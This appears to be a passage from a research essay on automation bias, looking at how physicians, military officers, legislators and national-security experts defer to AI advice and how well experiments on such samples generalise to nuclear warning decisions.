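Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by its bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate a chatbot's output critically. Half could consult normal recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. Nobody had to use the advice, but about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical digest.

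The physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for their reasoning and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the flawed set did no harm in the three cases where its advice was sound, it must have lowered scores by about 28 points in the others. Every physician had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done even worse.

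Jackson and colleagues found two studies that related clinicians' knowledge of AI to their performance with it. One found no effect, and the other found that knowledge harmed performance. In the aircraft task, reliance on AI at first rose with knowledge of it. These results are a reason not to assume that a short course on AI will make officers more careful.

Familiarity with a system can even encourage inattention. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested the company's Autopilot in the weeks before its first fatal American accident. According to an email that Kahn and colleagues quote, McNeill "got so comfortable" that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails or calls. One anecdote proves little, but McNeill presumably knew much more about the system than an ordinary driver did, so a lack of AI knowledge seems unlikely to explain his inattention.

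### Feedback, and the evidence that people never see

Experts can learn how far to trust a machine if they soon find out whether it was right. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied expert quiz players who competed with an AI's help. The players failed to use good advice on 3.9% of opportunities and followed bad advice on 1.7%, so they relied too much on their own judgment more often than on the AI's. Their trust in the AI became better calibrated over seven rounds, and the more skilled players were better calibrated.

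Feedback helps less if people's own decisions limit what they see. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had 105 physicians treat 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well in both groups, with 70% of patients recovering with it and 20% without it. The physicians learned each patient's outcome immediately.

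Participants gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They then rated its effectiveness, on a scale from 0 to 100, at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating for both groups was 50.

The physicians had partly produced the evidence that misled them. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 14 of the other 30, only because more of the first group got the drug. Someone who counted recoveries without separating treated from untreated patients would conclude that the AI was right.

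An earlier experiment by the same team found this pattern among anonymous internet users, though it did not describe the labels as coming from an AI. Medical training did not prevent the error. The disease was made up, so the physicians' medical knowledge could hardly have helped, but their training might have taught them to test the labels. Together, the two experiments suggest that experts act like the public when their expertise gives them nothing to check the machine against.

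Crews in a warning centre get feedback on false alarms but have no real attacks to learn from. Exercises can supply practice cases, but these show only how the system handles attacks its designers imagined.

### A long record of quiet nights

A duty officer who comes to trust a machine over many quiet shifts can easily misread its record, because the machine can be right almost all the time and still be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm.

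Suppose a system has gone 1,000 shifts without a false alarm. By the rule for short records, its chance of one on any shift is about 1 in 1,000. Let the chance of a real attack on an ordinary shift be one in a million, and assume that the system never misses one. When it finally sounds, the odds that the attack is real are

0.000001 / 0.001 = 1 to 1,000

The system is in a sense 99.9% reliable, but an officer who believed the alarm for that reason would be badly mistaken. In a severe crisis, with a 1% chance of attack during the shift, the odds that the alarm is real become 0.01 / 0.001, or about 10 to 1, and the officer should probably believe it. But this assumes that false alarms do not become more common in a crisis, when the other side's forces are moving and its aircraft are in the air.

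Domain expertise could help here if, like Petrov's, it includes a sense of what a real attack would look like and how likely one is. A technician who knows every detail of the software but nothing about the adversary's strategy would lack that sense.

### Who gets the blame, and what people already believe

Dratsch told RSNA, a North American society of radiologists, that people are less prone to automation bias when they feel accountable for their own decisions. Accountability could also increase this bias, depending on which mistakes the organisation punishes. If a hospital punishes doctors for missing a clot that the machine had found, but not for ordering an unnecessary treatment, the safest course for the doctor is to agree with the machine.

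Kahn and colleagues describe the US Army's management of its Patriot missile defence system as biased towards the machine and the US Navy's management of its AEGIS system as biased towards the human. Equally skilled operators could therefore defer to different degrees because of their doctrine and training. In nuclear warning, an officer could mistakenly ignore a real attack or start a war over a false alarm, and which mistake the officer expects to bring more blame probably depends on the state of the crisis.

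Experts may also defer selectively. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. Some of this resistance is reasonable, since an expert's first diagnosis is evidence. It becomes a bias when experts give advice more weight because it agrees with them.

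Suppose a general thinks an attack is 60% likely, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and receives two equally reliable AI reports. The report indicating an attack should triple the odds and the one indicating no attack should divide them by three, so together they should leave the general's estimate at 60%. If the general accepts only the report indicating an attack, the odds rise to 4.5 to 1, or about 82%. A colleague who started at 40% and also accepted only the report that fit their existing view would end at about 18%.

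The same expert could therefore be too sceptical of a warning in quiet times and too ready to accept one in a crisis. Measuring only average deference would hide this difference. To find out whether expertise helps officers judge the machine's advice or only makes them hold more firmly to what they already believe, experiments would have to vary their beliefs before the advice arrives and give them both warnings and all-clears.

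## How far are expert samples from the people who would decide?

Experiments on policy elites have recruited cadets, war college officers, members of parliament and national security analysts, who differ in their work and knowledge. None of the samples consists of heads of government, and probably few of the respondents have sat at a warning console. Each sample can represent only some of the people in the chain from the console to the leader, and only in some respects.

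### Which sample fits which role?

| Sample | Closest role | What they share with it | What they mostly lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Point cadets | Junior officer who operates a military system | Military education, age | Practice with the real system |
| US war college officers | Commander or senior staff officer | Rank, experience of command | Practice in reading warning data |
| National security experts and practitioners | Adviser to a head of government | Knowledge of policy, often years in government | A leader who is waiting for their advice |
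| Members of parliament | Head of government | Election, accountability to voters | Authority to order an attack |
| Homeland security and emergency professionals | Official who manages a crisis at home | Experience of emergencies | A part in nuclear decisions |

Rank is a poor guide to how well a sample matches the people who would decide. Petrov was a lieutenant colonel, so he was closer in rank to a war college student than to a cadet. But most war college students have not worked in early warning, and they may be little better prepared than cadets to judge a satellite reading.

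Kahn and colleagues defend their use of West Point cadets partly by arguing that the US Army overwhelmingly selects its leaders from the academy's graduates. That makes cadets a better sample of future generals than other students. But most cadets will never become generals, and those who do will have won many promotions. If the army tends to promote officers who are cautious or keen on new technology, its generals will differ from the average cadet even if no individual changes.

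British prime ministers normally come from the House of Commons, so a sample of MPs includes the kind of person who might one day make decisions in a crisis. This is less likely to be true of a sample of American legislators, because a president may never have sat in a legislature.

A head of government with no technical training may read a warning display much as an ordinary citizen would. A public sample could therefore represent this leader better than a sample of officers when the task is to judge whether an alarm is genuine. Legislators are probably a closer match for the decision whether to launch, since the German parliamentarians were more reluctant than citizens to use nuclear weapons. Experimenters may need to sample different groups to represent the same leader at different points in a crisis.

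### Who agrees to take part?

Even a sample from the right profession includes only people who agreed to participate. About 45% of the invited West Point cadets completed the aircraft task, 14% of the Bundestag's members answered the German nuclear survey, and 5.4% of the American state legislators whom Bram emailed took part in the experiments on minority rights.

A low response rate does no harm if the people who decline would have reacted like those who accept. If they would not, the damage grows as the rate falls:

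effect in the whole group = response rate × effect among participants + (1 − response rate) × effect among the others

Suppose AI advice raises launches by 4 percentage points among the people who take part in an experiment, and would have raised them by 12 points among those who were invited but didn't take part. With a response rate of 45%, the effect among everyone invited is 8.4 points. With a rate of 5.4%, it is 11.6 points, almost three times what the researcher observed.

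People who decline a survey may well differ from those who answer in ways that matter here. Those with the heaviest responsibilities have the least time for surveys, and those who work with secret warning systems may not be free to answer. A survey about AI also attracts people who find AI interesting. The West Point invitation reached cadets in every field of study, but they still chose whether to reply.

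Researchers can compare participants with the whole group on traits that are public. For example, the British MPs who answered the survey on automated nuclear threats had roughly the same party balance as the House of Commons. But a sample with the right party balance can still contain too many members who follow technology closely.

### Carrying a result from one population to another

Reweighting the results of an experiment on the public can predict the treatment's effect on elites if the two groups react differently only because they differ in some measured trait. It averages the effects for each type of citizen, weighting each type by its share among elites instead of its share of the public.

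In an invented case, AI advice raises launches by less among people who know more about AI:

| AI knowledge | Effect of AI advice on launches | Share of the public | Share of elites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | +20 points | 60% | 10% |
| Middle | +12 points | 30% | 40% |
| High | +4 points | 10% | 50% |

public: 0.60 × 20 + 0.30 × 12 + 0.10 × 4 = 16 points

elites: 0.10 × 20 + 0.40 × 12 + 0.50 × 4 = 8.8 points

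The researcher only has to ask elites a few questions to find out how much they know about AI, and doesn't need to put them through the experiment's simulated crisis.

The calculation assumes that a citizen and an official with the same AI knowledge react alike. Suppose officials must check a second source before acting, and this rule halves the effect at every level of knowledge. The true effect among elites is then 4.4 points, but the researcher will still predict 8.8 because they can't detect the rule from the public data.

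The aircraft task is a real example of this problem. Cadets knew more about AI than the young citizens did, but in Kahn and colleagues' regression, AI knowledge did not predict fewer errors. Weighting the citizens to match the cadets' AI knowledge would therefore have left the predicted error rate at about 18%, compared with about 8% for the cadets, so the knowledge index does not explain the difference.

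Reweighting also needs enough citizens of each type. In the 2022 survey, only 25 of 9,000 citizens (0.3%) answered both AI quiz questions correctly, compared with 33 of 236 cadets (14%). Matching the public to the cadets on this measure would require counting each of those 25 citizens about 50 times as much as before.

Such heavy weights waste most of the sample. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted people who would give an equally precise average:

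effective sample size = 1 / (sum of the squared weights), where the weights add up to 1

If the 25 citizens share 14% of the weight and the other 8,975 share the rest, the survey of 9,000 is about as precise as an equally weighted survey of 1,150. If half of some elite group could answer both questions, the 25 citizens would need half of the weight, and the survey would be about as precise as an equally weighted survey of 100.

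An experiment on the 25 would leave the effect of advice on them almost unknown. If 12 saw AI advice, the other 13 saw none, and about half of the 25 chose to launch, the margin of error on the effect would be about 39 percentage points. For the 33 cadets, it would be only slightly smaller, at about 34 points.

A researcher could get a larger group by counting everyone who answered at least one of the two questions correctly as knowledgeable. But this assumes that people who got one answer right react like people who got both, and someone who guessed one answer correctly may know no more than the average citizen.

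The invented case has a milder form of the same problem. If half of the 1,000 citizens see the advice and launch rates are near 50%, the estimated effect of 16 points for the public has a margin of error of about 6 points. The estimated effect of 8.8 points for elites has a margin of about 11, because half of that estimate comes from the 100 citizens with high AI knowledge, so the researcher could not be sure that the advice makes elites more likely to launch.

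### What more respondents cannot supply

Citizens vary in their knowledge of AI, but other features of a real decision hardly vary within a survey, because everyone answers alone, without official procedures or a superior officer. *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong, 2026) separates such differences between settings from differences between people, and shows why a larger sample does not help with differences between settings.

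Their main example tries to predict how access to small loans would affect household revenue in Bosnia and Herzegovina, using experiments from six other countries. The model has nine terms to estimate for differences between countries, such as interest rates, loan sizes and promotion, but six countries allow only five independent comparisons. Surveying more households in those countries would make each result more precise without adding another comparison.

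Suppose one experiment finds that AI advice raises launches by 16 points among people who decide alone with no set procedure. Another finds an effect of 4 points among similar people who work in teams under a strict procedure. Teamwork and the procedure together reduce the effect by 12 points, but even with a million respondents each, the two experiments cannot show how much each factor contributes, or how large the effect would be for a team with no procedure.

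Boyarsky and colleagues propose stating an assumption openly and reporting the range of effects it allows. If neither teamwork nor the procedure can change the effect by more than 10 points, and the two changes add together, then teamwork accounts for between 2 and 10 of the 12 points. The effect on a team with no procedure would then be between 6 and 14 points. That range is wide, but all of it is above zero, so the advice would still raise launches. The researcher could narrow the range by defending a stricter assumption or, better, by running a third experiment on teams without a procedure.

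### The same kind of machine in two armed services

Two American missile defence systems show how much the setting might matter. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS track incoming aircraft and missiles and guide interceptors towards them. Each can leave identification to its operators, identify targets by itself, or fire automatically unless a person intervenes. Kahn and colleagues compare how the two services trained people to use them in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*.

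Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics said training relied on rote drills at the expense of judgment. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. One arose from confusion between a Patriot battery and an enemy missile site. In the other two, Patriot misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of these incidents, the system was in a semi-automatic mode that required a person to approve the shot, and the operator approved it although the system had misidentified the target.

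The Navy relied more on its sailors. Several qualified people help identify a radar track on an AEGIS ship, and they can do it by hand even when the system is running autonomously. A 1991 training manual warns that the equipment that distinguishes friend from foe may be malfunctioning. The crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an AEGIS ship, overrode a correct identification. They were fighting Iranian vessels at the time and had intelligence that suggested an attack that weekend.

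The comparison makes it plausible that such differences in doctrine, training and staffing affect how far operators rely on a machine, but it is far from an experiment. Patriot crews may have only moments to stop a ballistic missile, which is a reason to favour automatic operation. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also blamed Patriot's displays and software in a review. The Navy's manual appeared three years after the *Vincennes* shot down the airliner, so it is weak evidence of what that crew had learned. The cases are famous because they ended badly, so they are a poor guide to how often either service's operators rely on the machine too much or too little.

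Rules can also require people to defer to a machine because it performs better. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes how US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from aircraft carriers. The flight computer sets the right angle, and manual corrections make a crash more likely. Under the flight manual, pilots must stay "out of the loop" but watch closely. A questionnaire about trust in automation would be little help in predicting what these pilots do, since they would follow the manual whether or not they liked it.

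Researchers who ran a paired experiment on Patriot operators and citizens could therefore mistake the effect of the Army's rules for a trait of its operators. If operators accepted wrong advice more often than citizens, they might be following a habit that the Army had taught them and could change. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning procedures within each sample. Half of the respondents would be told to accept the machine's recommendation unless they had a reason to reject it, and the other half to confirm it with a second source first. If the procedure changed both groups' answers more than the groups differed from each other, the armed forces would gain more from studying their rules than from recruiting more elites for experiments. In their West Point study, Kahn and colleagues suggest using team experiments to test for over-trust that comes from procedures.

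### Advisers, staffs and groups

An American president can order a launch without anyone's agreement, but does not reach the decision alone. Kertzer (2022) presented a study of 2,881 foreign policy deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, with estimates of how hawkish each of 1,073 officials was. According to the study, advisers' own inclinations towards using force affect what the state does, even though the president outranks them. If so, an experiment on advisers can reveal something about the final decision that an experiment on leaders would miss. These deliberations took place long before AI advisers, and most were probably far less hurried than the response to a missile warning.

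The way a group combines its members' views can change the effect of AI advice even if every member reacts to it the same way. Suppose three officials judge independently, and each favours an attack with probability *p*, which is 20% without the advice and 60% with it. The advice then raises the probability that at least two of them favour an attack, 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, from about 10% to 65%, and the probability that all three do, *p*³, from about 1% to 22%.

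| Who has to favour the attack | Without AI advice | With AI advice | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leader | 20% | 60% | +40 points |
| Two of three officials | 10% | 65% | +54 points |
| All three officials | 1% | 22% | +21 points |

A survey of individuals would find an effect of 40 points in every case. Majority rule makes the effect larger here because the advice moves each person from probable opposition to probable support. But officials who see the same display and listen to each other will not judge independently. If they always agreed with whoever spoke first, all three rows would match the single leader's.

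Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, tested how group discussion affects three biases that make people more warlike: taking bigger risks when losing, tending to think that an opponent's harmful act was deliberate, and undervaluing a proposal because the other side made it. Across three large experiments, groups were as biased as individuals, whether they had a leader or decided as equals. Diverse groups did no better than like-minded ones and were marginally more prone to dissent. In the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if it wasn’t just one man making call?* (2022), Kertzer says that groups sometimes seem to make worse decisions.

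This suggests that a bias found in individuals will probably persist when they decide as a group, which is encouraging for researchers who can survey only individuals. Undervaluing an opponent's proposal also resembles algorithm aversion, since in both cases people judge advice by its source. But the experiments did not test deference to a machine, and a group might be better than an individual at catching a machine's error if one member can read the data that contradict it.

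Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, put 214 national security experts from universities, intelligence agencies, the armed forces and government into 48 teams that acted as National Security Council officials. The scenario was a confrontation in 2026 between an American aircraft carrier group and many Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. Each team recommended a response to the president and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied how accurate the weapon was and how well its crew had trained. In the second stage, the president had used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it had misfired and killed Chinese militia members. China was then either escalating or trying to preserve the status quo.

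China's stance affected the teams' choices, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training did not. The wargame is too small to confirm the apparent conflict with the survey of war college officers, who individually gave higher trust ratings to more precise technologies. If 24 teams saw each level of accuracy and about half of them chose a given action, the margin of error on the effect of accuracy would be about 28 percentage points. The teams also chose rules of engagement instead of rating their trust, and the AI was in a weapon and gave them no advice. Nobody played the game alone, so it can't show how playing in a group affected the choices.

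Some researchers hope that language models could simulate officials who are too busy to take part. Lamparth and colleagues had three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) play the same game that teams of experts played. The models often chose the same actions as the experts, but their simulated players rarely disagreed with one another. Describing every player as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, did not significantly change the models' choices. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better. But a simulation whose results don't depend on who the players are cannot help establish whether elites react differently from citizens.

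The Taiwan exercise run by Chivvis and Kavanagh did include an AI adviser. They gathered technology and regional experts to work through a Chinese blockade of the island with a hypothetical assistant that could propose military actions and explain the likely consequences. The experts immediately wanted to know more about how the system worked and to weigh its suggestions against those of the people in the room. The AI gave them one more source of advice to assess before they could trust it, which could slow a decision down.

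The discussion also raised the opposite danger, that analysts might hesitate to contradict the AI. One expert compared its presence to having Henry Kissinger at the table. Chivvis and Kavanagh add that the agency that builds the system could gain influence over the others. If the best system belonged to the Department of Defense, for example, its assumptions might favour military options. A survey of individuals leaves out these pressures, because the respondent has no colleagues and no stake in which department owns the software.

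All of this comes from one workshop without a comparison group. It is useful for deciding what to test, but it can't show how often a real council would question an AI or give in to it.

### Has officials' use of AI made the surveys out of date?

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed citizens about aircraft in 2022. The war college officers answered in 2023, the British MPs in 2024 and the West Point cadets in 2025. Munger (2019), in *Knowledge Decays*, argues that findings about a fast-changing subject can become less valid over time, and treats this as an ordinary problem of external validity. On this view, a survey from 2022 is evidence about a different population, even if the same people are still in office.

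Military use of AI has grown. According to the West Point study, the US Central Command reportedly made extensive use of the Maven Smart System in the 2026 war against Iran. Maven combines data from many sources to help identify targets, and it gave senior commanders information within minutes that used to take hours or days. Even before 2026, one Army corps using Maven with 20 people had matched the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Officers who have worked this way have experience that few of those surveyed in 2023 can have had. Their staffs are also smaller, which leaves fewer people who might notice an error.

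It is harder to say whether experience makes officers defer more or less. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) expects people to overrate a new technology at first, which encourages automation bias, and says they may come to underrate it as it improves. This is a theory, and Horowitz acknowledges that the evidence on AI in nuclear systems is nascent at best. The American radiologists rejected fewer of their tool's findings in the second year than in the first, which suggests that people may also rely on a machine more as they get used to it.

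Reweighting can correct for part of the change. Suppose that in the invented case, growing use of AI changes the shares of elites with low, middle and high knowledge of AI from 10%, 40% and 50% to 0%, 20% and 80%. If people at each level still react as before, the effect of AI advice on elites falls from 8.8 points to 5.6. A researcher can calculate the new effect from the old experiment and a new survey of AI knowledge.

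The correction fails if people with the same knowledge react differently now than they did in 2022, which only a new experiment could show. AI systems have become much more capable since then, so a well-informed officer may have good reason to trust one more. If the effect at the high level rose from 4 points to 10, the effect on elites would be 10.4 points, higher than before instead of lower.

Some findings will go out of date sooner than others. Opinions about whether AI is more accurate than people could change within a year, and an organisation's rules can change overnight if a commander issues a new order. A person's skill at recognising an aircraft has little to do with progress in AI. Targeting staffs are also the first to gain experience with Maven, which does not mean that heads of government or warning officers have had any practice with AI warnings of a nuclear attack.
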